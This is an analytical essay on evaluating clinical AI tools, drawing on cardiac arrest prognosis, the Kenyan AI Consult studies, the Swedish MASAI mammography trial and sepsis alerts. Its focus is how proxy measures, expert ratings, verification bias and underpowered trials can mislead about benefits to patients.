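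Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 comatose patients at one American centre. The outcome with continued treatment was unknown for 1,431 of them, mostly because doctors had withdrawn life support, and otherwise because the patients had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The recovery rate with continued treatment could therefore have been anywhere from 26%, counting only known recoveries, to 86%, counting every unknown outcome as a recovery, and a range that wide is of little use to a doctor advising a family.

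Researchers asked 38 international experts to estimate each patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. Three or four experts usually reviewed a case together but answered separately. In 36% of cases they all put the chance below 1%, and in 16% they all put it at 1% or more. In the remaining 48%, their estimates fell on both sides of 1%, a threshold that earlier research had identified as important to clinicians.

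Careless mistakes do not seem to be the main reason for the disagreement. When experts saw 34 of the cases again at least a year later, their typical answer did not change. The study also included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts, and no expert put these patients' chances of recovery below the 25–50% category. That is reassuring, but it tests only whether experts recognise patients who will do well. They may still be too pessimistic about the patients whose outcomes with continued treatment are unknown, because they trained in hospitals where such patients die after treatment ends. They also knew that these patients had died.

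In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used these estimates to test prediction models. Their data covered 2,497 patients from the same centre, 1,429 of them with unknown outcomes. The table compares a model trained only on known outcomes with one also pulled strongly towards the experts' average estimates.

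| | Trained on known outcomes | Pulled towards experts |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of patients with known outcomes (AUROC, 1 is perfect) | 0.882 | 0.884 |
| Error in probabilities for the same patients (Brier score, 0 is perfect) | 0.116 | 0.407 |
| Average distance from experts, patients with unknown outcomes | 41 points | 5 points |

AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher probability of recovery to a patient who recovered than to one who did not. The models perform equally well on this common measure, but families of patients with unknown outcomes would receive very different predictions depending on which model was used.

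Neither model is clearly better. Patients whose doctors had stopped treatment tended to be in deeper comas, and the first model probably overestimates their chances because it learned from a group in which 68% recovered. The second agrees closely with the experts but predicts known outcomes badly. Its Brier score on those outcomes is 0.407, much worse than the score of about 0.22 that would come from giving every one of those patients a 68% chance. Models between these extremes agreed with the experts more than the first model did but were less accurate on known outcomes.

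A deployer should therefore report both results and not treat closeness to the experts as accuracy. Shen and colleagues likewise describe the estimates as imperfect references that may reflect uncertainty no expert could resolve. Elmer and colleagues warn that if experts reason from fundamentally different views, their average may be "a nonsensical quantity". They suggest instead using the range from the most pessimistic estimate to the most optimistic.

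### Are experts still the best standard?

The case for relying on experts is that hospitals already trust them with these decisions, and nobody has a better standard for cases without a known outcome. On this view, an AI should not have to agree with experts more than they agree with one another. In *Discrepancy Ratio*, Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues compare how much an AI disagrees with the experts to how much the experts disagree with each other. They found that their models did better than the best human experts in two medical imaging tasks.

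That conclusion assumes that estimates closer to the panel's are better. Suppose one expert estimates a patient's chance of recovery at 10% and another at 30%. An AI's estimate of 20% is 10 points from each of theirs, while the experts are 20 points apart, so the AI appears more accurate than both. But the true chance could be 30% or 5%, and in either case one of the experts is closer to it than the AI.

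Elangovan and colleagues show how averaged labels can also make a weak AI look like an expert. They tested three radiologists and several AI models on chest X-rays, using the majority label from five other radiologists as the answer. The three radiologists matched the majority label 95% of the time when all five had agreed, but only 63% of the time when the five had split three to two. Some of this drop is expected, because a radiologist with typical views would side with a three-to-two majority about 60% of the time.

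The models' weaknesses were visible only on the clear cases, where the panel was unanimous. One task was to spot medical devices such as tubes, scored from 0 to 1 on a measure that penalises both missed devices and false alarms. On the unanimous cases, the radiologists scored 0.98 and two of the models scored more than 0.20 lower. On the cases that split the panel, the radiologists scored 0.72 and the models about 0.76. A hospital that looked only at the overall average could conclude that AI and radiologists were equally good.

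Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of panel agreement. This is a good compromise between the two views because it relies on experts where they agree and doesn't invent a right answer where they disagree. The approach doesn't protect against mistakes that the whole panel shares. Experts may also agree about the quality of care without predicting how patients will fare. In Kenyan clinics, a physician panel rated AI-assisted care more highly, but patients' outcomes did not improve.

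## Primary care clinics in Kenya: better expert ratings, unchanged patient outcomes

Two studies at Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, help show whether better-rated care is better for patients, as deployers who rely on expert ratings assume. When clinicians had an AI tool, physicians who read the patients' records rated the care more highly, but patients did not measurably recover more often. The trial may have been too small to detect a real benefit, or the tool may have improved the records more than the care.

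### How AI Consult works

Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised internship but are not doctors. Officers type their notes into an electronic record, and each time they finish a main field, such as the history, diagnosis or medication, Penda's tool AI Consult sends the notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. A green mark means the model found no problem. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer still makes every decision.

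OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a case in which a clinician had diagnosed tonsillitis, but the patient's blood test also showed anaemia. AI Consult pointed this out, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses.

The model receives only what the officer has typed, so it cannot flag a child's laboured breathing if the officer hasn't recorded it. If the model flags an antibiotic as unjustified by the notes, the officer can clear the alert either by cancelling the drug or by adding a line to the notes that justifies it.

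### Fewer errors in the records

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers the tool's introduction between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, scored the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing that the study involved AI. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The table covers visits from 1 March, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. The approximate error rates were calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report.

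| | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18%) |

Two physicians independently read 1,387 of the records and agreed only modestly on which contained errors (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). Their disagreement alone does not undermine the comparison if they were equally accurate in both groups.

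Penda's staff also phoned patients eight days after the visit and reached about 39% of them. Of these, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### A trial that followed the patients

A later randomised trial, with funding from the Gates Foundation, used patient outcomes as its main measure. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients and phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit.

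The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool, but this interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

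The same panel rated the records of 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for the completeness of the notes.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 284 cases. The other 716 must include at least 484 in which the clinician followed some or all of the advice, because clinicians ignored it in only 232. Many of these clinicians had probably acted on only part of some good advice, which would limit how much the tool could help patients. Some may also have had good reasons that they did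 not write down.

Reviewing only red alerts leaves out the errors the tool missed. In the earlier study, physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the last treatment alert was red, but also in 34% of those where it was green.

### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

The raw figures show slightly more failures with the tool, while the adjusted odds ratio suggests fewer. This can happen when the two groups contain different mixes of clinics. An invented example has two clinics, one of which treats sicker patients:

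| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but looks worse overall, because most of the patients treated with it came from the clinic where failures are common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

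Patients from each clinic were also unevenly split between the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of patients in the AI group and 9% in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to the tool, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it is. The adjustment also accounts for differences between clinicians, so that many failures by one clinician are not treated as independent evidence against the tool.

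The tool looked better in 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. But the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the 14 results are not independent evidence for it.

The adjusted result is the fairer comparison, but readers who see only one of the figures may get the wrong impression. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a statistically nonsignificant 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the AI group had more failures. The University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, gives only the raw failure rates of 2.2% and 2.0%.

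### How many patients would a trial need?

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. The earlier study gave little reason to expect such a large effect. If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and the errors the tool prevents were as dangerous as the rest, a 13% reduction in treatment errors would lower the failure rate only from 2.0% to about 1.75%. The effect could be larger if the tool mainly prevents the most dangerous errors, or smaller if many failures have other causes.

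For 80% power and 5% significance, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.6%, which is close to the trial's adjusted estimate, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0157) / 0.004² ≈ 17,300.

The formula assumes that patients are independent. But patients who see the same clinician are all affected by that clinician's habits, so 90 patients of one clinician provide less information than 90 patients of different clinicians. The researchers allowed for this clustering by multiplying the sample size by 1.5.

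| Change to detect | Patients per group | With allowance for clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.6% | 17,300 | 26,000 |
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.75% | 46,000 | 69,000 |
| Hospitalisation or death, 0.4% to 0.3% | 55,000 | 82,000 |

With about 4,700 patients per group, the trial had less than a one in three chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.6%. Bilal Mateen, a senior author on the trial, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, which is close to the total for the third row.

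The control group may also have benefited from the tool. The earlier study ended four days before the trial began and took place at mostly the same clinics. Unless clinicians stayed in the same groups, many in the trial's control group had recently spent up to 11 weeks with AI Consult. During those weeks, the share of visits in the AI group that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which Korom and colleagues interpret as clinicians learning to avoid common mistakes. If the learning lasted, the trial would underestimate the tool's effect, just as the Dane County trial could have done if the judge learned to guess the risk scores.

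### Most patients recover anyway

About 98% of patients in the control group had no treatment failure, even though the earlier study's raters had found treatment errors in more than half of visits without the tool. Most of these errors evidently do not cause a failure within two weeks. A patient who takes an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold will usually recover, so the tool can improve the prescribing decision without changing the recorded outcome.

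Two weeks may also be too short to see some benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high, and she heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. If she had sent him home, he might have seemed well two weeks later, and the trial would have recorded no failure.

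The trial found no sign of a delayed benefit from finding and treating more high blood pressure, a condition that causes harm later. Clinicians with the tool newly diagnosed it in 4.7% of adults, compared with 5.5% in the control group, and there was no clear difference in how often the two groups of clinicians started treatment. These results are imprecise.

Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading proxy outcome. In the earlier study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Perhaps some patients went elsewhere because they had not received the antibiotic they wanted. A tool that prevented unnecessary prescriptions could therefore lead more patients to seek further care. In the trial, physicians judged each reported event, which should have reduced this problem.

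### When AI edits the record that reviewers read

The remaining possibility is that AI Consult improved the notes more than the care. By the end of the first study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Better notes help the next clinician who sees the patient, but they also change the record that a deployer checks for errors.

Suppose that the true rate of diagnostic errors is 30% in both groups, and that reviewers catch 70% of these errors. Without the tool, notes are sometimes so brief that a sound diagnosis looks careless, and reviewers wrongly flag 20% of correct diagnoses. With the tool, fuller notes reduce these false alarms to 12%. Reviewers then flag

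- 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 35% of diagnoses without the tool, and
- 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.12 = 29% with it.

This is a relative fall of 16%, the same as in the first study, even though no diagnosis improved. The numbers are invented, but they show that a modest change in how reviewers respond to the notes could produce the whole effect. Hiding the AI's alerts from reviewers would not prevent this, because the clinician has already worked the AI's suggestions into the record.

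The bias can also go the other way. If the tool prompts a clinician to write down a low oxygen reading and the clinician then ignores it, the reviewer will see a mistake that a shorter note would have hidden.

Penda's management gave clinicians another reason to edit their notes by tracking how often each clinician's visits ended with a red alert still in place and showing clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits ending in red fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. Some clinicians will have cleared alerts by improving the treatment and others by improving the wording, and the rate does not show how many did each.

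Using AI as the reviewer makes this problem worse. Treatment errors fell by 13% when physicians graded the records, but by 19% and 22% when two other OpenAI models did. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people work towards it. Clinicians had revised their notes to satisfy one OpenAI model, and similar models then graded those notes.

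Still, the tool probably changed treatment as well as the notes. Physicians in the first study found fewer wrong prescriptions in the AI group, and in the trial, spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient. The spending figure doesn't depend on how well clinicians write, but it comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. Among patients with a fever, a similar share received antibiotics in both groups.

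### Reviewers who had seen the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers who had read the notes with physicians who had examined the patients. The study involved 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Each worker saw a patient, drafted a care plan and could then revise it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

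The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the feedback improved care in 95% of visits. But the physicians at the clinics found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the error rate for the revised plans was only about one percentage point lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

Academic physicians then reviewed the notes for 59 of the patients. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans. Physicians at the clinics found an improvement of only 4 points for the same patients, which was not statistically significant. The researchers had picked these patients because their harm ratings were high or changing, so the figures do not apply to patients in general. With so few cases, some of the difference between the two groups of reviewers may also be due to chance.

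The academics may have been right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and the academics gave the revised plans more credit for treating it. They had more training and may have been better at judging long-term risks. The physicians at the clinics had met the patients and may have doubted that these patients would keep up the treatment. Like the psychiatrists who disagreed about chatbots, the two groups may have had different standards.

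Laboratory results provided a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion of the notes. After the AI's feedback, workers added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, but only one of each was positive. They also removed 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In that last case, the AI had advised confirming malaria with a test before treating it, but the worker removed the test and kept the drug.

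These results may not apply to Penda. Nigerian community health workers have narrower training than Kenyan clinical officers, and for ethical reasons they did not treat the patients in the study. But the study shows that reviewers who see only the notes can find a benefit that physicians who know the patients do not find.

### Is a better process enough?

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool did not reduce treatment failure and that any benefit is probably modest. Their estimates range from 13 fewer to 1 more treatment failure per 1,000 patients. Mateen calls the findings "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham press release.

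They also see strong evidence that the tool improved the quality of care, and suggest that better diagnoses and treatment plans may eventually benefit patients. Mateen expects an "important incremental effect" and is working to introduce the tool in other countries. In its account of the first study, OpenAI also emphasises the reduction in errors. Inferring patient benefit from better treatment is reasonable where the link between treatment and outcome is well established. If a tool gets more patients with severe infections onto the right antibiotic, we don't need a new trial to show that the antibiotic works. But the inference requires evidence that patients received better treatment, and the panel's ratings of the notes are weak evidence of that.

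The trial's abstract describes the tool as safe, which is a stronger claim than the data support. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so a large increase in these events remains possible. According to the article's discussion, the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

The tool's low cost is a better argument for keeping it. The language model costs about $0.04 per patient, so if it prevented one treatment failure per 1,000 patients, each prevented failure would cost $40 in model fees. That excludes staff time, which may be the larger expense. Visits in the first study took a median of 16 minutes with the tool and 13 without it, but in the trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

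## Breast cancer screening in Sweden: waiting years for the outcome

The researchers in Kenya could phone patients after two weeks, but a hospital that uses AI to read mammograms may wait two years to learn which cancers it missed, because a woman whose scan looks normal goes home without further tests. The first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening, Sweden's MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), enrolled its first participants in April 2021 and published its main outcome in January 2026. By then the developer had been selling a newer version of the software for about a year.

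### How the AI changed the reading of scans

In European screening programmes, two radiologists usually read every mammogram, because the second may notice a cancer that the first missed. Double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, according to an estimate that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. Double reading also takes a lot of time from radiologists, who are in short supply.

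In MASAI, a computer randomly assigned each scan either to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. The system also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more, and radiologists were instructed to read the scan before displaying these marks. The radiologists decided which women to recall for further tests.

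The AI therefore gave advice and determined how many people looked at each scan. The trial measures only the combined effect. If the marks helped radiologists find 20 more cancers but removing the second reader made them miss 10, the trial would show a net gain of 10. A hospital that dropped its second reader but didn't use the marks could do worse than before.

### Five years from first scan to main result

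Lång and colleagues checked safety after about 80,000 women. They could have stopped the trial if detection had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. Detection was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, and radiologists in the AI group had done 44% fewer readings. Recruitment ended in December 2022 with 105,934 women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) then reported detection for all participants.

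The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years if there is no next round. Women in Sweden usually attend every 18 months to two years, so the researchers had to follow the last participants until December 2024, and they allowed another six months for cases to reach the cancer register. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the result in The Lancet. The table combines the last two reports, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

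| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
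| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers while doing 44% fewer readings, and they recalled almost the same number of healthy women.

### Why 12% fewer interval cancers does not prove a reduction

There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, so the rate was 12% lower with AI. But MASAI was a non-inferiority trial with an agreed margin of 20%, so the AI would pass if the researchers could rule out an increase in interval cancers larger than that.

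The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so the AI passed. Showing that it reduces interval cancers would require an upper end below 1. The data are compatible with a range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

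The researchers had planned to test for superiority as a secondary question, but *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing* (Hall, 2026) quotes them acknowledging that the trial "was not powered to show superiority". Confirming a fall from 1.76 to 1.55 would take about 590,000 women in each group, by the formula used for the Kenyan trial.

Some coverage overstated the evidence. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* called MASAI the first demonstration that AI improves outcomes for patients with breast cancer. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez treated the 12% as a real and clinically relevant improvement. The improvement may be real, but the difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance.

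Gommers and colleagues also report fewer interval cancers of the more dangerous kinds in the AI group. The largest difference was in invasive cancers other than luminal A, the subtype with the best prognosis. The AI group had 43 of these, 27% fewer than the 59 in the other group, but a rough 95% interval runs from 51% fewer to 8% more.

The trial gives a good answer to the question it was designed for, whether radiologists can do far fewer readings without an unacceptable rise in missed cancers. Statistics cannot determine what rise is unacceptable, so Lång and colleagues chose a margin of 20% more interval cancers by weighing these cancers against the radiologists' workload. In a group of this size, that would have meant about 19 more women with interval cancers, and a patient might have chosen a smaller margin.

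### More cancers found, but which ones?

The statistical evidence that detection rose was much stronger than the evidence that interval cancers fell, and it was public a year earlier. But higher detection alone could not show whether the AI helped women, because a screening programme can find more cancers by catching dangerous ones it would have missed or by picking up more harmless ones.

Overdiagnosis means detecting a cancer that would never have caused the woman any trouble in her lifetime. She may have surgery she did not need, and once the surgeon has removed the tumour, nobody can find out whether it would have harmed her. Her case still counts as a success if screening is judged by the number of cancers detected.

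Lång and colleagues were concerned about this after their first analysis, in which screening found 60 in situ cancers with AI and 38 without. These cancers have not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some never will. Older detection software had found more in situ cancers but no more invasive ones, and it also raised false alarms.

The full results were more reassuring. The AI group had 76 more cancers, of which 53 were invasive. Each group had three low-grade in situ cancers of the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless. Triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type unlikely to be harmless, numbered 16 with AI and 6 without. But 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, which tend to grow slowly.

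*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, interprets the additional cancers as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But these features are weak evidence on their own, because a dangerous cancer found early can look like a harmless one.

The final results allow a further check. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of women with cancer.

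| | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | +76 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | −11 |
| Total | 420 | 355 | +65 |

The AI group had 65 more cancers in total, with a plausible range of roughly 10 to 120. If the AI had found only cancers that would otherwise have appeared within two years, the two groups' totals would be about equal. Any of the surplus not due to chance must be cancers that would have appeared later or never.

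The next screening round should help to show whether the AI found the extra cancers early or overdiagnosed them. If it found them early, radiologists will find fewer cancers in the AI group next time, whereas overdiagnosis would not cause that drop. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says in Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team plans to study that round.

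The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it does not rule out overdiagnosis either. Gommers and colleagues' sensitivity figures match the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers, which is 338/420 with AI. Sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4% (338/431) if all 76 additional cancers had been harmless and interval cancers had stayed at 93. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the three MASAI reports measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

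### Women who never get a firm answer

Only recalled women have the further tests that can establish whether they have cancer, and in MASAI about 2% of participants were recalled. Judging a test only on the people whose condition doctors went on to check causes an error called verification bias. As with bail, the decision determines which outcomes are visible, although a missed cancer usually becomes visible later.

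In the safety analysis, the AI gave 490 scans its most urgent warning, an "extra high risk" flag. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled 189, and 136 of them had cancer, which is 72% of the women recalled but only 28% of all those flagged. Nobody immediately tested the other 301, so the radiologists could not know how many cancers they had dismissed. The low recall rate does show that they were not simply following the AI's flags.

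Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, show how much an accuracy figure can change with follow-up. They ran Google's AI on the old mammograms of 115,973 British women and checked for cancers found in the 39 months after the mammograms. The middle row of the table is calculated from their other results.

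| Cancers counted | Number | Share the AI flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screening | 876 | 91% |
| Those, plus interval cancers | 1,212 | 73% |
| Those, plus cancers found at the next screening | 2,001 | 54% |

The 91% covers only cancers that radiologists had already found, so it leaves out any that both they and the AI missed. The 54% is too harsh a measure of mistakes, because some of the later cancers would not have been visible on the first scan. By the same standard, the first radiologist to read each scan found 44%. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of the AI's three figures, so a hospital should ask how long the follow-up was and which cancers it included.

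### What a hospital can check during the wait

A hospital needs to monitor its new system during the two-year wait for outcomes. It can use early indicators, which are measurements available within days or weeks. The MASAI researchers monitored the overall recall rate because a fall below its earlier level of 2.1% could have meant that radiologists were missing cancers.

Large faults show up clearly in recall rates. Kelly and colleagues also ran Google's AI in the background at 12 London screening sites, without affecting anyone's care. After about two weeks, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The researchers had set its threshold using scans from years earlier, and both the equipment and the radiologists' habits had changed since. Raising the threshold lowered the AI's rates to 6.7%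 and 10%.

Smaller problems can leave the recall rate unchanged. In MASAI, the rate differed by 0.2 percentage points between the groups, while cancer detection differed by 29%. An AI that led radiologists to recall the wrong women could reduce detection by a similar amount without affecting the recall rate. The share of recalled women who have cancer is more informative. It was 30.5% with AI and 25.5% without. Biopsies provide this figure fairly quickly, but overdiagnosis also raises it.

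To find missed cancers, a hospital can regularly match its screening list against a cancer register, which also includes cancers diagnosed elsewhere. Registers can be slow, so Lång and colleagues checked the medical records of recalled women by hand. Local records alone may not be enough. Kelly and colleagues found that British screening services' own databases could be missing interval cancers, so they added known cases to match the rates in a national system.

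When interval cancers are diagnosed, radiologists can look again at the earlier scans. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* describes a review of 46 cases. Radiologists judged that the original readers had missed 8 of the cancers, that 10 had shown minimal but significant signs, that 9 had shown only non-specific signs, and that 19 had not been visible. Such a review helps a hospital separate mistakes from cancers that grew after the scan, so it can learn something from a handful of cases, long before it has enough to compare rates.

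These reviewers knew that every woman had developed cancer, and hindsight makes a faint shadow look more suspicious. A hospital can reduce this bias by mixing in scans of women who stayed healthy and by not telling reviewers which scans radiologists had read with AI.

Lång's team is also running the AI on the control group's scans, which radiologists read without seeing a score. The researchers can then compare scans with similar scores in the two groups. If seeing a low score makes radiologists less careful, they should miss more cancers among low-scoring scans in the AI group than in the control group. A hospital could do the same with any scans it still reads without AI. But it would have to keep reading some scans that way, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already started to introduce the technology.

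### A software update before the result

MASAI tested Transpara 1.7. Version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, as the last participants were completing their follow-up. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms from 2009 to 2018, whose outcomes were already known.

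| Cancers given the highest score, 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 642 of 737 (87.1%) | 689 of 737 (93.5%) |
| Interval cancers | 90 of 200 (45.0%) | 89 of 200 (44.5%) |

Larsen and colleagues suggest that the new version, which appears better, might increase detection by more than the 29% in MASAI. But radiologists had already found the cancers in the first row without AI, so the update brought the scores closer to their judgement. It did not give the highest score to more of the cancers they had missed.

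Individual interval cancers also changed score, although the totals were almost identical. Version 2.1 raised the score of 23 interval cancers to 10 and lowered the score of 24 that had previously scored 10. Under the MASAI rules, a different number of radiologists would therefore have read the scans of 47 of these 200 women.

None of this suggests that version 2.1 is unsafe, but a hospital using it is relying on the trial's result plus an assumption that radiologists will do equally well with the new scores and marks. Lång and colleagues stored the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run later versions on them. Such tests can quickly reveal large changes in the scores, but not changes in how radiologists respond to them.

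Radiologists' use of the AI may also change over time. The increase in detection was 20% in the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have been learning to use the AI and trusting it more. Lång and colleagues warn that trust could also become over-reliance. Results from a system's first two years may therefore underestimate or overestimate its performance in the fifth.

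### When acting on an alert changes the outcome

In breast screening, a biopsy shows whether a woman has cancer before treatment begins. When a hospital's AI warns of sepsis, however, doctors often have to give antibiotics before they know whether the infection will become dangerous. If the treatment works, the patient never develops sepsis, and the alert looks like a false alarm.

Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Staff treat them all and prevent sepsis in 20. The records now show 20 correct alerts and 80 false alarms, although only 60 alerts were false. If staff had ignored every alert, the records would show 40 correct ones, and the alert would look twice as accurate. Developers who retrained the model on the records of the treated patients would be using data that wrongly labels 20 at-risk patients as false alarms.

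*Augmentation or erosion?* cites an independent evaluation of a sepsis model already in use, in which the model's ranking of patients had an AUROC of 0.63 (chance would give 0.5). That is poor, but the figure alone cannot show whether successful treatment made the model look worse than it was.

Treatment can also make a model look better than it is. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues at the University of Michigan examined a sepsis model sold by Epic, a large supplier of medical records software. Its AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. This fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when the researchers left out predictions made after doctors had begun testing for or treating a suspected infection. The model seems to have depended largely on signs that doctors were already worried.

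A hospital can avoid both problems by comparing outcomes for all patients with and without the alert, instead of judging which alerts were correct. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues did this in a trial that introduced an electronic sepsis alert to 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals, in random order. The risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was about 15% lower with the alert (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). The alert used a simple rule based on breathing, blood pressure and alertness, so the result does not show that AI alerts save lives.

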